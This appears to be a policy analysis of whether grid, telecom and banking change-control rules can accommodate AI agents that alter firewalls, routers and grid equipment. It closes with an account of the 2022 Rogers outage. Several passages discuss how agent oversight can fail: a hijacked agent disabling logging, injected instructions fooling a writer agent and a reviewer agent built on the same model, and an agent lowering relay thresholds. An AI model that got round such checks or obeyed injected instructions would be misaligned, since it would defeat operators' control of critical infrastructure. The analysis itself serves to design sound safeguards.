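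The list that NERC uses to grade the severity of violations also supports this reading. For Part 1.1, it describes a process that did not include authorisation, but does not separately mention a single change that lacked authorisation. This is weaker support, because operators must also show that they follow their process in practice.

An auditor who disagreed could argue that Part 1.1 requires operators to authorise changes, and that an example of evidence cannot replace that duty with a different one. On this reading, a record that authorises a system is good evidence only if it also determines which changes the system will make. Approving a parent image meets this test because every copy will contain the same patches, but telling an agent to "keep vendor connections working" leaves the agent to choose the changes later. The drafters' description supports this reading, since they wrote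 of authorising "intended changes" and what will occur when a machine starts.

The auditor has a better argument based on the purpose of CIP-010-5, which is to prevent and detect unauthorised changes. If a utility authorises its agent to make any change the agent considers useful, none of the agent's changes can be unauthorised. An intruder who took control of the agent could switch off security logging, and the 35-day check would show a change by an authorised system. The check works only if the authorisation has limits that somebody can compare with the changes actually made.

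This argument rules out unlimited authority but not a narrower grant. The utility could authorise its agent to add only inbound rules for traffic from three listed vendor addresses to one server on two ports, and only after a test on a copy of the firewall. Each rule could expire after 30 days. Any other change would go to the utility's change board. An auditor could compare the record of this authorisation with the firewall's history and identify any rule that exceeded it. The people who approved the authorisation would also have known the worst the agent could do within those limits.

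Such an arrangement would resemble the isolated network segment that the drafters describe, where a system separate from the machine making the repairs checks the result against a policy that an administrator wrote. An agent could likewise propose a firewall rule, and an ordinary program that the agent cannot alter could check the addresses and ports. A virtual machine can wait outside the live network until it passes, but the firewall is already in service, so the program would have to check each rule on a copy before anyone or anything applied it.

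The standard's other checks would still apply to each change, but they cannot make up for a vague authorisation. Suppose a firewall rule mistakenly admits 256 addresses when the vendor needs one. Part 1.4 requires the operator to verify that the change has not adversely affected the altered control. The change is meant to let someone through the firewall, so the operator can recognise the harm only by comparing the rule with a statement of who should get through. If the agent wrote both the rule and the statement, it could make the same mistake in each, and the automatic verification would pass. The statement therefore needs to come from the original request or from limits that a person set.

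The grant would need to identify the version of the agent it covers, since a model update could change the agent's behaviour. Even a well-drafted grant would not settle whether the agent may have the access it needs, because other CIP standards, written with human staff in mind, govern that. CIP-010-5 also does not specify who may sign the grant. It does not expressly stop an operator from letting one automated system authorise another, although the operator would remain legally responsible for the result.

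Regulators may not learn quickly how operators use this freedom. In Order No. 919, FERC objected to a different part of the new standards, which lets operators excuse themselves from certain requirements, including parts of the 35-day check, when a system is technically incapable of meeting them. FERC worried that it and NERC would know only about the exceptions that auditors happened to find. It ordered NERC to set clear criteria for exceptions, make operators report each one and send FERC an annual summary.

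The order contains no similar reporting duty for operators that authorise systems to automate changes. NERC and its regional bodies could find these authorisations through audits and spot checks, and operators must keep their evidence for three years. But an operator that switched to CIP-010-5 in November 2026 could give an agent standing authority over its firewall, and its regional body might not see the record until the next audit.

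## Can an AI agent hold the access and the role that grid rules give to people?

An AI agent cannot be a System Operator, the certified person who runs part of the grid from a control centre, because NERC defines a System Operator as an individual. It is less clear whether an agent can have a login to the control centre's computers. NERC wrote its access rules for employees and contractors, and some of the rules make no sense for software, but none expressly forbids a utility from giving software an account.

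An engineer with a login can add a firewall rule, which changes the configuration of a computer system. A person in the operator role can open a circuit breaker, which changes the grid itself and may cut off customers' power before anybody can review the decision. NERC covers the two acts in separate standards, so a utility could let an agent configure computer systems without letting it operate the grid.

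### Access to the control centre's computers

NERC's *CIP-004-7*, the standard on personnel and training, is meant to reduce the risk from "individuals accessing BES Cyber Systems". It applies to high-impact systems, medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach, and supporting equipment such as firewalls. It therefore covers anyone who logs in to the control centre's firewall to open the vendor's port.

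Before an engineer gets that login, the utility must confirm the engineer's identity and check seven years of criminal history, including every place where the engineer lived for six months or more. The engineer must complete training on nine topics, including the visitor programme and incident response. The utility must also authorise the access based on need. If the engineer leaves, the utility has 24 hours to remove remote access.

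Software has no criminal or residence history to check. But some of the duties in grid rules concern accounts and access in general, and those could apply to an agent with its own account.

| Duty in CIP-004-7 | What the wording covers | Does it fit an agent's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity and check criminal history, at least every seven years | Individuals with authorised access | No |
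| Train before granting access, then every 15 months | Authorised access, though the list for grading violations counts untrained individuals | Not in any useful sense |
| Authorise access by need | Electronic access | Yes |
| Check every quarter that access has an authorisation record | Individuals with active access | Only if the agent counts as an individual |
| Review privileges every 15 months | All user accounts, groups and roles | Yes |
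| Remove access after a departure or transfer | The individual's access | No, because an agent does not resign |

Requiring training and a background check for software as well as people would bar programs that utilities already use. Backup programs, vulnerability scanners and patching servers log in to protected machines under their own accounts, and utilities don't run criminal checks on them. A strict auditor could still argue that an AI agent may not have authorised access because it can have neither training nor a background check, but this reading also produces odd violation counts. Granting access to four individuals without background checks is a violation of the most severe grade, so a utility would immediately commit one by starting four copies of the same agent.

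The personnel duties make more sense if they apply only to people, and the agent is treated as a program whose account the utility must authorise and review. Background checks and training help a utility decide whether to trust somebody who will have to use judgement, so it loses little by skipping them for a backup program, which uses none. But an agent has something closer to an engineer's discretion, and under this reading it gets the same scrutiny as the backup program and is left out of the quarterly check. A utility can partly make up for this by adding agents to the quarterly check and testing each one before it gets a login, although CIP-004-7 does not require either.

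Some people in the industry would rather change the standard. Tom Alrich, who has blogged about the CIP standards since 2013, describes a February 2026 discussion among well-known grid security specialists in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* The specialists took it as given that the standards should expand to admit AI and discussed how to do it. Alrich was appalled, and argues that NERC should never rewrite CIP-004 so that agents count as people who have passed the background check and the training.

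Alrich's case rests on two tests that people normally apply to a risky technology. They ask whether they can assess the risk before deploying it, and whether they can count on the supplier to fix a serious fault or at least disclose it. Older expert systems met the first test because engineers could read their if-then rules. Nobody can read a language model that way, and a supplier who blocks one bad behaviour cannot be sure it won't return in a slightly different form.

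Alrich's argument is strong against an agent with free access to switch the grid, but weaker against one with a narrow login. No engineer offers the "100% certainty" that Alrich writes the grid needs, and NERC's own standards assume that people and equipment will sometimes fail. A utility can also limit the damage an agent could do without being able to predict its behavior, for example by restricting its access to three vendor addresses.

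The successor standard, CIP-004-8, does little to settle whether an AI agent can hold authorised access. NERC asked FERC in its *Errata and Supplemental Petition for Approval* to retire CIP-004-7 along with the other standards that the virtualisation package replaces. A draft of NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-004-8* (2023) describes "conforming changes" that extend the rules to shared infrastructure, such as a server that hosts several virtual machines. An agent that manages such a server would need authorised access to it, but extending the rules to more machines does not determine who or what may log in to them.

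### The people behind the agent

An agent with a login also gives access to whoever can instruct it. Suppose the utility's agent can edit the firewall's rules, and a planner in another department can send it requests. The planner has no firewall account and has not been through the background check. If the agent will open a port at the planner's request, the planner can in practice change the firewall. It is safer to treat everyone who can direct the agent as having the agent's access, and to screen and train them accordingly. This includes vendor staff who can change its instructions, since CIP-004-7 also covers contractors and service vendors.

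A utility could let the agent use an engineer's account instead of creating one for it. The engineer has passed every check, so the records would look complete. But the agent's changes would appear in the logs as the engineer's, and an investigator might be unable to tell which of them opened a port. When the engineer changed jobs, the utility would have to remove access that the agent still needed, and it might be tempted to leave the account open.

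The departure rules apply when a person leaves or changes jobs, and nothing comparable happens to an agent with its own account. If the agent's owner resigns, the utility will close the owner's accounts, but the agent will keep running with nobody responsible for it. For high-impact systems, the utility must also change the passwords of any shared accounts the departing person knew within 30 days of the departure. It would be sensible to replace the agent's keys at the same time and name a new owner, or else switch the agent off.

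An agent that only reads data can also fall under the access rules, because CIP-004-7 has a separate requirement for access to BES Cyber System Information. Texas RE's *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information* defines this as sensitive data that could allow unauthorised access to the grid and that poses a direct security threat. A complete set of firewall rules with a network diagram would probably qualify, but a single network address out of context would not.

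Under this requirement, an individual has access only if they can both obtain the information and use it, so somebody who can copy an encrypted file but cannot decrypt it does not have access. NERC's *CIP-004-7 Technical Rationale* explains that the requirement dates from a project to let utilities use outside storage and analysis, such as cloud services. It works well for storage, where the utility can keep the encryption keys. But a language model normally needs the text in readable form, so a utility that sends its firewall rules to a model in the cloud must find out which of the provider's employees could retrieve them. The model itself is not an individual, so on the literal wording, it does not have access even when it reads the firewall rules.

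### What FERC's auditors found in 2026

AI tools have already reached these networks. In October 2026, FERC released a staff report with lessons from that year's CIP audits. The auditors, joined by staff from NERC and its regional bodies, had examined several US companies in the twelve months to September 2026, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an analysis by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. The third of the FERC report's three lessons concerns access to BES Cyber Systems and their information "facilitated by super intelligence (artificial intelligence) tools".

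Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* reports that FERC's examples of these AI tools are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The auditors found that companies were increasingly embedding such tools in environments subject to the CIP standards. The companies generally had them under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access. The audits are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the tools could change a setting and how many only summarised documents.

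FERC staff tied the lesson to the parts of CIP-004-7 on authorising access, revoking it and protecting information, but not to the parts on training and background checks. This suggests that they see an AI tool as a way for people to gain access rather than as a new kind of employee. It is not a ruling on whether an agent may have its own account.

Staff also offered points to consider under four other standards, which cover network perimeters, system security, protection of information and supply chain risk. The report creates no new requirements, and its recommendations that go beyond the standards are voluntary. The series does not represent the views of FERC's commissioners, and the 2025 edition of FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) carries a notice that its contents are not binding on the Commission. An auditor may well ask about AI tools after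 reading the report, but could find a violation only under the standards.

The consultancy Ampyx Cyber points out that an approved tool can gain new powers. A utility might authorise a read-only assistant in January, and in March somebody might enable a connector that lets it submit or execute changes. No one files a request because the product is the same. CIP-004-7 requires a review of privileges only every 15 months, so the utility might not notice until April of the following year. Ampyx Cyber advises utilities to reopen the access decision whenever a tool gets new permissions, connects to another system or no longer needs a person's approval. It also lists evidence to keep for each such event, such as a record of the permissions before and after.

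The report's second lesson describes another gap that agents could widen, though the lesson itself is not about AI. In two arrangements, a parent company or a contractor controlled power plants for several generator operators from one control centre. Each operator rated its own systems as low impact, although together the plants met the criteria for medium impact. CIP-004-7 exempts companies that have only low-impact systems.

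Suppose a vendor sells one agent to a dozen wind farms, each small enough to count as low impact. If the agent can start and stop the turbines at all of them, a single error or break-in could affect their combined output. MRO's *CMEP Track Day 1* (2026) notes that FERC issued a final rule in March 2026 on CIP-003-11, which sets baseline cyber security for low-impact sites. But CIP-004-7 would not require anyone to screen the people directing the agent unless someone first counted the sites together.

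### The System Operator

NERC's glossary defines a System Operator as an individual who "operates or directs the operation of" the bulk electric system in real time at the control centre of one of three kinds of organisation. Transmission operators run the high-voltage lines, balancing authorities match generation to demand, and reliability coordinators oversee a wider area and can give orders to the other two.

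Another NERC standard, PER-003, requires these organisations to staff their real-time positions with System Operators who hold a NERC certificate. Candidates earn it by passing an exam in subjects such as emergency operations, voltage control and protection systems, and keep it through continuing education. A modern language model might well pass the exam, but it still would not be an individual, and because agents are so inconsistent, a pass would be weak evidence of competence.

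PER-003 does let a trainee without a certificate perform an operator's tasks under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. A utility might want to treat its agent like the trainee. The provision is about personnel, so it does not strictly apply, but it is the closest thing in the standards to a description of a supervised agent. The supervisor would have to be at the desk while the agent works, so reading its log the next morning would not be enough.

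System Operators run the grid partly by giving commands. NERC calls a command to change or preserve the state of grid equipment an Operating Instruction, and defines it as coming from "operating personnel". Discussing possible solutions does not count as an Operating Instruction, so an agent that lists three ways to relieve an overloaded line has not issued one. The operator issues one when they pick an option and order a power plant to reduce its output.

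COM-002, the standard on operating communications, guards against misunderstanding. When an operator gives an operating instruction by voice to one other person, the recipient repeats it back and the operator confirms or corrects it. This catches a breaker number that was misheard, but not one that was wrong before the operator read it out. If the agent recommends breaker 112 when the problem is at 121, and the operator reads out the recommendation, the recipient will repeat "112" and both people will have followed the procedure.

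### When software recommends and a person confirms

Control rooms relied on software for advice long before language models existed. Transmission operators must ensure that the grid is assessed at least every 30 minutes, both in its present condition and for what would happen if a line or generator failed. Computers do the calculations, and NERC allows an outside service to provide them. Other software, called automatic generation control, adjusts the output of power plants every few seconds without the operator approving each change.

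An agent that recommends switching actions fits easily into this arrangement, because a certified operator still occupies the position and gives the command. The definition of a System Operator, the certificate and the rules on instructions do not specify how the operator must reach a decision. They set no minimum time for considering a recommendation and do not require a second source of information. An operator who clicks "confirm" after a second has therefore directed the operation of the grid, as has one who studies the recommendation for ten minutes.

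Tom Alrich opposes giving agents control but accepts using them for advice. In the Energy Central article, he writes that an authorised person may follow a model's advice without any problem under the CIP standards, because the model has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes. The figure comes from NERC's test for which computers to protect, which covers any computer whose failure or misuse would harm the grid's facilities within 15 minutes of when it was needed.

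This seems too lenient on advice that operators follow at once. If an intruder alters the recommendations and the operator confirms each one within a minute, the harm could occur well within the time limit. NERC's guidance on categorising systems includes situational awareness among the functions to consider, and utilities protect the screens and alarms that operators depend on, even though a person decides whether to operate the breakers. The test probably doesn't cover an agent that operators occasionally consult for planning, but it could well cover one that tells them what to switch during an emergency. The utility would then have to protect that agent as it protects the rest of the control system.

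An operator can confirm an agent's recommendation too quickly without being naive, because two hundred correct recommendations give a sensible person some reason to trust the next one. Alrich, by contrast, sees a security problem only if the operator would "blindly do anything" an agent suggested, and thinks anyone that naive would be a bigger worry for the industry than AI.

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024, but white papers cannot amend standards, so it did not change the operator's legal role. A utility that wants an operator's confirmation to be a real check has to set its own rules for it. For example, it could show the operator the measurements behind each recommendation and require a second operator for actions that would cut off customers.

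System Operators also have a role in change management. Under TOP-001, a standard on transmission operations, a transmission operator must give its System Operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of its telemetry and control equipment and the associated communication channels. For example, if an agent's firewall update would interrupt substation measurements for five minutes, a certified person must have the authority to refuse the timing. CIP-010 does not require a person to have this authority. A utility that gives its agent standing authorisation therefore still needs a way for the control room to stop changes of this kind.

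### Machines that already act alone

The strongest precedent for an AI agent on the grid is equipment that disconnects customers automatically. NERC's CIP-004-7 standard covers companies including owners of systems that can shed 300 megawatts or more of load "without human operator initiation".

Underfrequency load shedding is the most familiar kind. The North American grid runs at 60 hertz, and the frequency falls when generation cannot keep up with demand. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Relays monitor the frequency and cut off blocks of customers when it drops below set levels, to keep the rest of the system running. A collapse can take seconds, which leaves an operator no time to decide.

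A remedial action scheme is more specialised. NERC defines it as one that detects "predetermined" conditions and automatically takes corrective action, such as shutting down a generator or disconnecting load. For example, if two of the three lines out of a valley fail together, a scheme might immediately shut down a power plant whose output would otherwise overload the third.

People review and approve these systems before they act. Under PRC-012, the owner of a new remedial action scheme must submit its design to the reliability coordinator, normally a different organisation. The coordinator has four months to review it, unless the two agree on another schedule. The owner must resolve any reliability problems the coordinator finds and get its approval before putting the scheme into service. Functionally modified schemes go through the same review.

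Afterwards, planners re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years and check that it does not interfere with others. The owner tests most schemes at least every six years. Whenever a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner has 120 days to analyse what happened. Load shedding programmes have their own standard, PRC-006, under which planners simulate shortages of up to 25% of demand and reassess the design at least every five years.

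The review's treatment of misfires is especially useful for thinking about agents. For most remedial action schemes, planners must consider what would happen if a faulty component made the scheme operate when it should not. The grid has to withstand that mistake within set limits. Reviewers need to know that a misfire would be tolerable, but they don't need proof that the scheme will never misfire, which is the kind of certainty that Alrich demands of agents.

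They can do this because the scheme has a short list of actions. If it can trip only one power plant, engineers can simulate losing that plant at the worst possible moment. An agent that could open or close any of 20 breakers would have more than a million combinations, even before counting differences in order and timing. Its triggers would be open-ended too. It might respond to an operator's comment or a misleading line in a maintenance report, whereas a scheme responds to conditions that engineers chose beforehand.

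Load shedding is automatic because waiting for a person would defeat its purpose. An agent opening a port for a vendor has no such deadline, so load shedding is a weak precedent for removing the approver there. Relays also shed load rarely enough for engineers to study each event at length, which a utility could not do for an agent that made fifty changes a day.

The comparison holds best for an agent that chooses among a few actions that engineers have already reviewed as though each might happen at the worst time. As with firewall rules, something the agent cannot alter would have to enforce the list of actions. The agent should also have no login to the relays and controllers of the existing schemes. With that access, even an agent that never shed load itself could make a relay act too late by lowering its trigger from 59.3 to 58.3 hertz.

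## What do telecom resilience rules require before a network change?

British law requires one person to propose certain network changes and a second person to approve them. The main telecom rules in the European Union, the United States, Canada and Australia have no equivalent. They make operators follow a procedure, notify the government or answer for an outage. Each company decides who approves a change.

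### The British two-person rule

The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* requires British operators to take measures against "security compromises" and to respond when they happen. Ofcom, the communications regulator, applies the term to anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality, so it covers a faulty router update that cuts off phone calls as well as hacking.

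The detailed duties are in *The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022*, which are also law and bind all but the smallest operators. Regulation 8 requires "significant or manual changes to security critical functions" to be "proposed by one person" the operator has authorised and "approved by another person from among the responsible persons". Both steps must come before the change. A function is security critical if its operation is likely to have a material impact on the whole network or a material part of it. The core routers of a national network would qualify, unlike one customer's broadband line.

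The "responsible persons" are those the operator has made responsible for its security measures. They must understand how the network operates, have appropriate knowledge and skills, and be competent to assess suppliers' recommendations. In British legislation, "person" can include a company but not software. An AI agent therefore cannot approve a change, and on a literal reading it cannot propose one either. It can write the change, but an authorised person has to propose it and a second person has to approve it.

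The British rule makes separation of duties a legal requirement, which the North American grid standard CIP-010 does not. It also leaves less room for standing authorisation. If two people approve an agent to balance traffic between core routers and it later shuts down a link, nobody has proposed or approved the shutdown. A fixed list of permitted actions would be easier to defend, although the regulations don't mention approving changes by class.

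### Is an agent's change "manual"?

The regulations require two people for any significant change and for any minor change made manually, so only minor automated changes are exempt. They also require operators to change security critical functions "through automated functions where possible", which encourages operators to automate minor changes, which are then exempt.

The regulations don't define "manual" or "significant". An engineer who logs in to a core router and types a command is making a manual change, and a script that sends the same command is making an automated one. An agent that logs in, reads the configuration and works out which command to type is harder to classify. Its change isn't manual in the ordinary sense, because no person makes it, but the agent chooses its own commands, as the engineer does.

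In Britain, Ofcom's *Network and Service Resilience Guidance for Communication Providers* lists "repeatable and predictable outcomes" among the benefits of automation. Unlike scripts, improvising agents mostly do not offer such outcomes, which suggests that the difference between the two matters.

The classification also affects monitoring, because operators need a way to produce immediate alerts of "all manual amendments to security critical functions". If an operator classes its agent's work as automated, the agent could make a hundred minor changes overnight without a second person's approval and without triggering these alerts. The operator would still have to log the agent's access and promptly analyse its activity. The regulations don't explain whether a hundred minor changes can together count as a significant one.

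An operator could avoid the uncertainty by letting the agent choose only among tested scripts, which count as automated under any reading of the rules. Or it could treat everything the agent does as manual, which is legally safer but would require two people for every change.

The regulations are clearer than the grid standards about whether software may have a login. They require credentials that individually identify "each user or system" with authorised access to security critical functions, so they allow for systems with their own access.

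### What British guidance adds

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) sets out how the government prefers operators with a relevant turnover of at least £50 million to meet their legal duties. The code is guidance, so an operator may comply in other ways, but Ofcom can demand an explanation and courts must take the code into account where it is relevant.

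By 31 March 2027, these operators should make operational changes only through a formal change process, except during emergencies and outages. By the same date, they should require "sign off by two authorised persons" before anyone modifies the databases and systems that define how the network operates. This measure has no exception for minor or automated changes, so two people should sign off even when an agent makes a trivial edit to the database from which the routers take their settings. For operators that follow the code, this closes part of the gap in the regulations.

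The code lets operators temporarily suspend security requirements in an emergency. They must record the reason and the period, audit the event, and then check that the suspension has not compromised the network. Regulation 8 has no express emergency exception. An operator that skipped approval to restore emergency calls would probably argue that the two-person rule is part of a wider duty to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and that waiting for approval would not have met that standard.

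The July 2026 revision of the code added advice on automation. Operators should consider which activities suit automation, validate the input, check the output, and work out how easily they could reverse a failed change or return to manual work. Every automated process needs a named business and operational owner. The owner is answerable for an agent but is not an approver, and may never see a particular change.

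According to the government's change log for the *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), automation functionality is itself likely to be security critical and to be a "Network Oversight Function", the code's term for a component that oversees and controls the security critical ones. Under the code, a limited set of people must authorise management access to such components in advance, and operators must monitor changes to them in real time. An agent that configures core routers would therefore belong among the best-protected systems in the network.

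The code's access measures would also restrict such an agent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects privileged access to be temporary, tied to a ticket with a specific purpose, and automatically revoked when the ticket closes. A permanent login to the core routers would probably conflict with this. When an outside company administers network equipment, it should connect through a point that the operator controls, with a trouble ticket or an approved change reference. A supplier's agent would need a ticket or reference just as the supplier's engineers do.

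Ofcom's resilience guidance is less specific about approval. It adapts parts of ITIL and calls for a "robust change management process", but it doesn't say who must approve a change. The 2024 text lists questions to consider, such as whether the operator has tested the change in a representative environment at full load, avoided busy hours, and prepared test cases to run before and after the change.

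Ofcom also discusses "AI Operations", in which machine learning analyses a network's performance and changes the network automatically. Ofcom expects this to prevent some faults and speed up repairs, but warns of significant outages if the software or its logic fails. After such a failure, the operator needs to be able to explain the system's decision, so that the same conditions are less likely to cause another failure. This standard is hard to meet with an agent built on a language model, because the reasons the agent gives for an action may not be what produced it.

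Ofcom also warns that if engineers manage a router over the same network that carries customers' traffic, a bad change can cut off both the customers and the engineers, and somebody then has to drive to the site. An agent's automatic rollback would fail too, because the agent could no longer reach the router. A separate management network avoids this problem, and Ofcom expects operators to consider building one.

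Ofcom revised the guidance in June 2026. The trade body Comms Council UK reports in *Ofcom publishes updated resilience guidance for telecoms providers* (2026) that the revised guidance covers change management and the risks of automation and AI, and that Ofcom will use it as a starting point for enforcement action over outages. The news site ISPreview compared the two versions in *Ofcom Update Guidance on Power Backup and Resilience in UK Mobile Networks* (2026), and the clearest change it found was about backup power for mobile masts.

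### Rules in the EU, North America and Australia

NIS2, the EU's main cyber security directive, covers telecom and many other sectors, and takes effect through each member state's laws. It requires operators to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risk, including security in the development and maintenance of systems. A company's management body must approve and oversee these measures. This makes people responsible for the security programme, but NIS2 does not require anyone to approve each change.

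A more detailed EU law, Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, does have a clause on change management. It directly binds these kinds of company:

- providers of domain name system (DNS) services, and registries of top-level domains
- cloud, data centre and content delivery providers
- managed service and managed security service providers
- online marketplaces, search engines and social networks
- trust service providers, which issue electronic signatures and similar certificates

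Telecom operators are not on the list, so the clause applies to them only if they also provide a listed service, such as cloud hosting. It covers software releases, configuration changes and emergency changes. Companies must document changes and, depending on their risk assessment, test them and assess their potential impact beforehand. If an emergency prevents this, they must record the result and explain why they could not follow the procedure. The clause does not mention approval, so an agent could carry out every step. The regulation separately requires companies to segregate conflicting duties "where applicable", which a supervisor could use to object to an agent checking its own work.

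In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has no general rule that operators must test, document or approve network changes. It relies mainly on outage reporting. As of 2025, a telephone operator had to notify the FCC within two hours of discovering an outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and potentially affected 900,000 user-minutes, for example 30,000 users for half an hour. A final report, including the cause, was due within 30 days. Companies that carry 911 calls to emergency call centres also had to certify each year what they did about backup power, diverse circuits and network monitoring. Industry best practices developed with the FCC cover change control, but they are voluntary.

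Canada responded to the 2022 Rogers outage mainly with reporting duties. In 2023 its telecom regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), ordered operators to report major outages within two hours of learning of them and to file a fuller report within 14 days. Bill C-8, introduced in June 2025, proposed to let the government order operators to take specific steps to secure their networks. Neither measure specifies who approves network changes.

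After its Optus outages, Australia added duties to keep customers informed and to protect access to Triple Zero, the emergency number. Separately, section 30EB of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators to notify the government before making changes likely to have a "material adverse effect" on their capacity to protect a critical telecom asset. In its *Notification requirement factsheet* (2025), the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre treats any change to core or sensitive systems or services as likely to qualify. Its examples include launching an email service and moving equipment abroad.

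Under this reading, an operator would probably have to notify the government about giving an agent control of core routers. Taken literally, the reading would also require a notice for each change the agent then made to a core system, which would be unworkable at fifty changes a day. An operator would be wise to agree with CISC beforehand on what a notice about an agent should cover. The duty is only to notify, and the operator still chooses who approves the change.

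The table compares what each of these rules requires.

| Rule | Status | What it requires | Human approver for each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK security regulations | Law | Proposal and approval by two people before the change | Yes, if the change is significant or manual |
| UK code of practice | Guidance | Formal change process, with two people signing off on some changes | Yes, for systems that define the network's operation |
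| Ofcom resilience guidance | Guidance | "Robust change management process" | No |
| NIS2 | Law, through national legislation | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures | No, management approves the measures as a whole |
| Regulation 2024/2690 | Law for the listed digital companies | Documentation, with testing and assessment based on risk | No |
| FCC outage rules | Law | Report after a large outage | No |
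| CRTC order | Law | Report after a major outage | No |
| Australian notification duty | Law | Notice to the government of certain changes | No |

### Process rules and outcome duties

Process rules prescribe the steps an operator must follow, while outcome duties prescribe a result, such as connecting emergency calls, and let the operator choose the steps. The British two-person rule is a process rule, so if an agent makes a significant change to a core router without approval, the operator is in breach even if the change improves service for every customer.

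Under a strict outcome duty, an operator is equally responsible whether an agent or an engineer makes the mistake. If an agent misroutes emergency calls, the operator has failed to connect them. The operator may be able to recover money from the agent's supplier under their contract, but it still answers to the regulator. Ofcom likewise holds that an operator keeps operational responsibility for work it outsources.

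Many telecom duties fall between the two. A duty to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures aims at a result, but an outage does not prove a breach, because even a careful operator can have one. In 2024, Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million after a fault disrupted the UK's emergency call service for more than ten hours. The immediate cause was an error in a configuration file, but Ofcom mainly criticised BT's inadequate warning systems and its poor procedures for assessing the problem and recovering from it. An operator whose agent caused a similar failure could expect questions about the agent's limits, prior testing and the plan for switching to manual control.

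Outcome duties suit new technology because they let operators replace a required approval with a better check. For example, an operator could rely on automated tests on a copy of the network if they catch more faults than a second engineer would. The British rule would require both. But an outcome duty is enforced mostly after the harm, and a fine may be much smaller than the cost of an outage to everyone who depended on the network. A company can also run a dangerous process for years without a failure. A process rule applies from the first change, but two people can comply with it by approving a change that neither has read.

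### The stricter rule for banks

EU financial law goes further than EU telecom law and explicitly requires approval for changes to computer systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. It requires them to ensure that all changes to their computer systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner".

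The rule on independence comes from Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, a legally binding technical standard under the Act. Companies must have mechanisms to ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions that request and implement them. The rule covers changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems and security parameters, and unlike the British rules, it has no exemption for minor automated changes. Companies also need procedures for abandoning or reversing a failed change, and for assessing and approving emergency changes after making them.

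The EU rule is broader than the British one but less definite about who approves a change. The British regulations refer to persons, while the EU rule refers to "functions", which most naturally means parts of an organisation with their own responsibilities. A bank could therefore argue that an automated check run by its risk department is an independent approving function, but a British telecom operator could not argue this for a significant change to a security critical function.

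### Would two agents on one model be independent?

Suppose a bank's network team has an agent that writes firewall changes, and its risk department has another that approves them. The agents have separate accounts, instructions and managers, but both run on the same model. The technical standard does not cover this case.

The arrangement provides some independence because the network team cannot instruct the risk department's agent or change its criteria. A manager in a hurry therefore cannot order an approval. If "functions" means departments, the bank can reasonably argue that it complies.

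The bank has a weaker argument if independence is also meant to catch mistakes. Suppose the first agent writes 50 faulty changes. A reviewer that catches 90% of faults would let 5 through. But suppose 30 of the 50 faults come from a misunderstanding of the firewall that both agents share, and the second agent catches only 20% of those. It would let through 24 of them and 2 of the other 20, or 26 in total. The bank might not notice, because the second agent could still catch 90% of the faults in a general test.

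The agents could also fail together for other reasons. An attacker who hides an instruction in a change request may fool both agents with the same wording. If the supplier updates the model, both agents may change on the same day.

The second agent is useful because a second pass by the same model can catch slips. But a supervisor could reasonably find that separate accounts and managers do not "ensure" independence when one misunderstanding can mislead both agents. The supervisor could find this even if a defender of the arrangement argued that human reviewers also share blind spots, especially if they trained together, and that the law has never required them to think differently.

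Using models from two suppliers would help, though both may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. An ordinary program that rejects any rule outside set limits would fail in different ways from either agent. The bank could also test the second agent on the first agent's real mistakes, because faults invented by a tester may not include the ones the two agents share.

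## How did approved changes cause large outages before AI agents?

Rogers in Canada, AT&T in the United States and Optus in Australia each caused a major outage between 2022 and 2025 by making a planned change to its own network. The changes at Rogers and Optus had gone through the companies' change processes, which rated the risk of both too low. AT&T made its change without adequate testing and review. People carried out all three changes, though at Rogers an algorithm set the risk rating.

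### Rogers, July 2022

In the summer of 2022, Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases. The core's central routers carried traffic for mobile phones, home internet and business lines. During the sixth phase, at 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, staff deleted a filter from the routers that feed the core. The core routers crashed within minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service. The outage lasted about 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the CRTC, Canada's telecom regulator.

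Routers exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. The routers feeding the core held routes across the whole internet, and the filter limited how many they passed on. Without the filter, they sent the core routers more routes than those could store or process. Rogers could have prevented the crash by limiting how many routes each core router would accept, but it had not done so.

Rogers had rated the start of the upgrade as high risk and the next changes as medium. Its algorithm then rated the sixth phase as low because earlier phases had succeeded. A low rating meant that staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory, get approval from more senior people or give it extra scrutiny. Xona Partners found that this went against industry practice, which is to treat changes to routing filters as high risk and test them in a laboratory. Rogers also audited the settings in each change,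 but the audit did not flag the deletion.

An incident manager at Rogers called colleagues together 47 minutes after the deletion, but finding the cause took about 14 hours. Engineers normally reached the routers through the core network that had just failed, so they couldn't read the error logs, and Rogers had to send people to remote sites. Many staff couldn't phone each other because their phones used the Rogers network. By 6 a.m., the chief technology officer was warning rival operators about possible cyber attacks.

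Rogers had also made several changes during the same overnight maintenance window, which made it hard to decide which one to reverse. Engineers at first focused on the core routers instead of the routers that were flooding them. Many customers could not reach 911 during the outage, and Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that run the 911 network.

Afterwards, Rogers limited the routes its core routers would accept, built a separate network for managing its equipment and replaced the risk algorithm. The new algorithm would have rated the deletion as high risk and put it in a restricted class that needs stricter audits and approval. Xona Partners judged the improvements satisfactory overall, but cautioned that the algorithm was complex and that its effectiveness could be judged only once it was in use.

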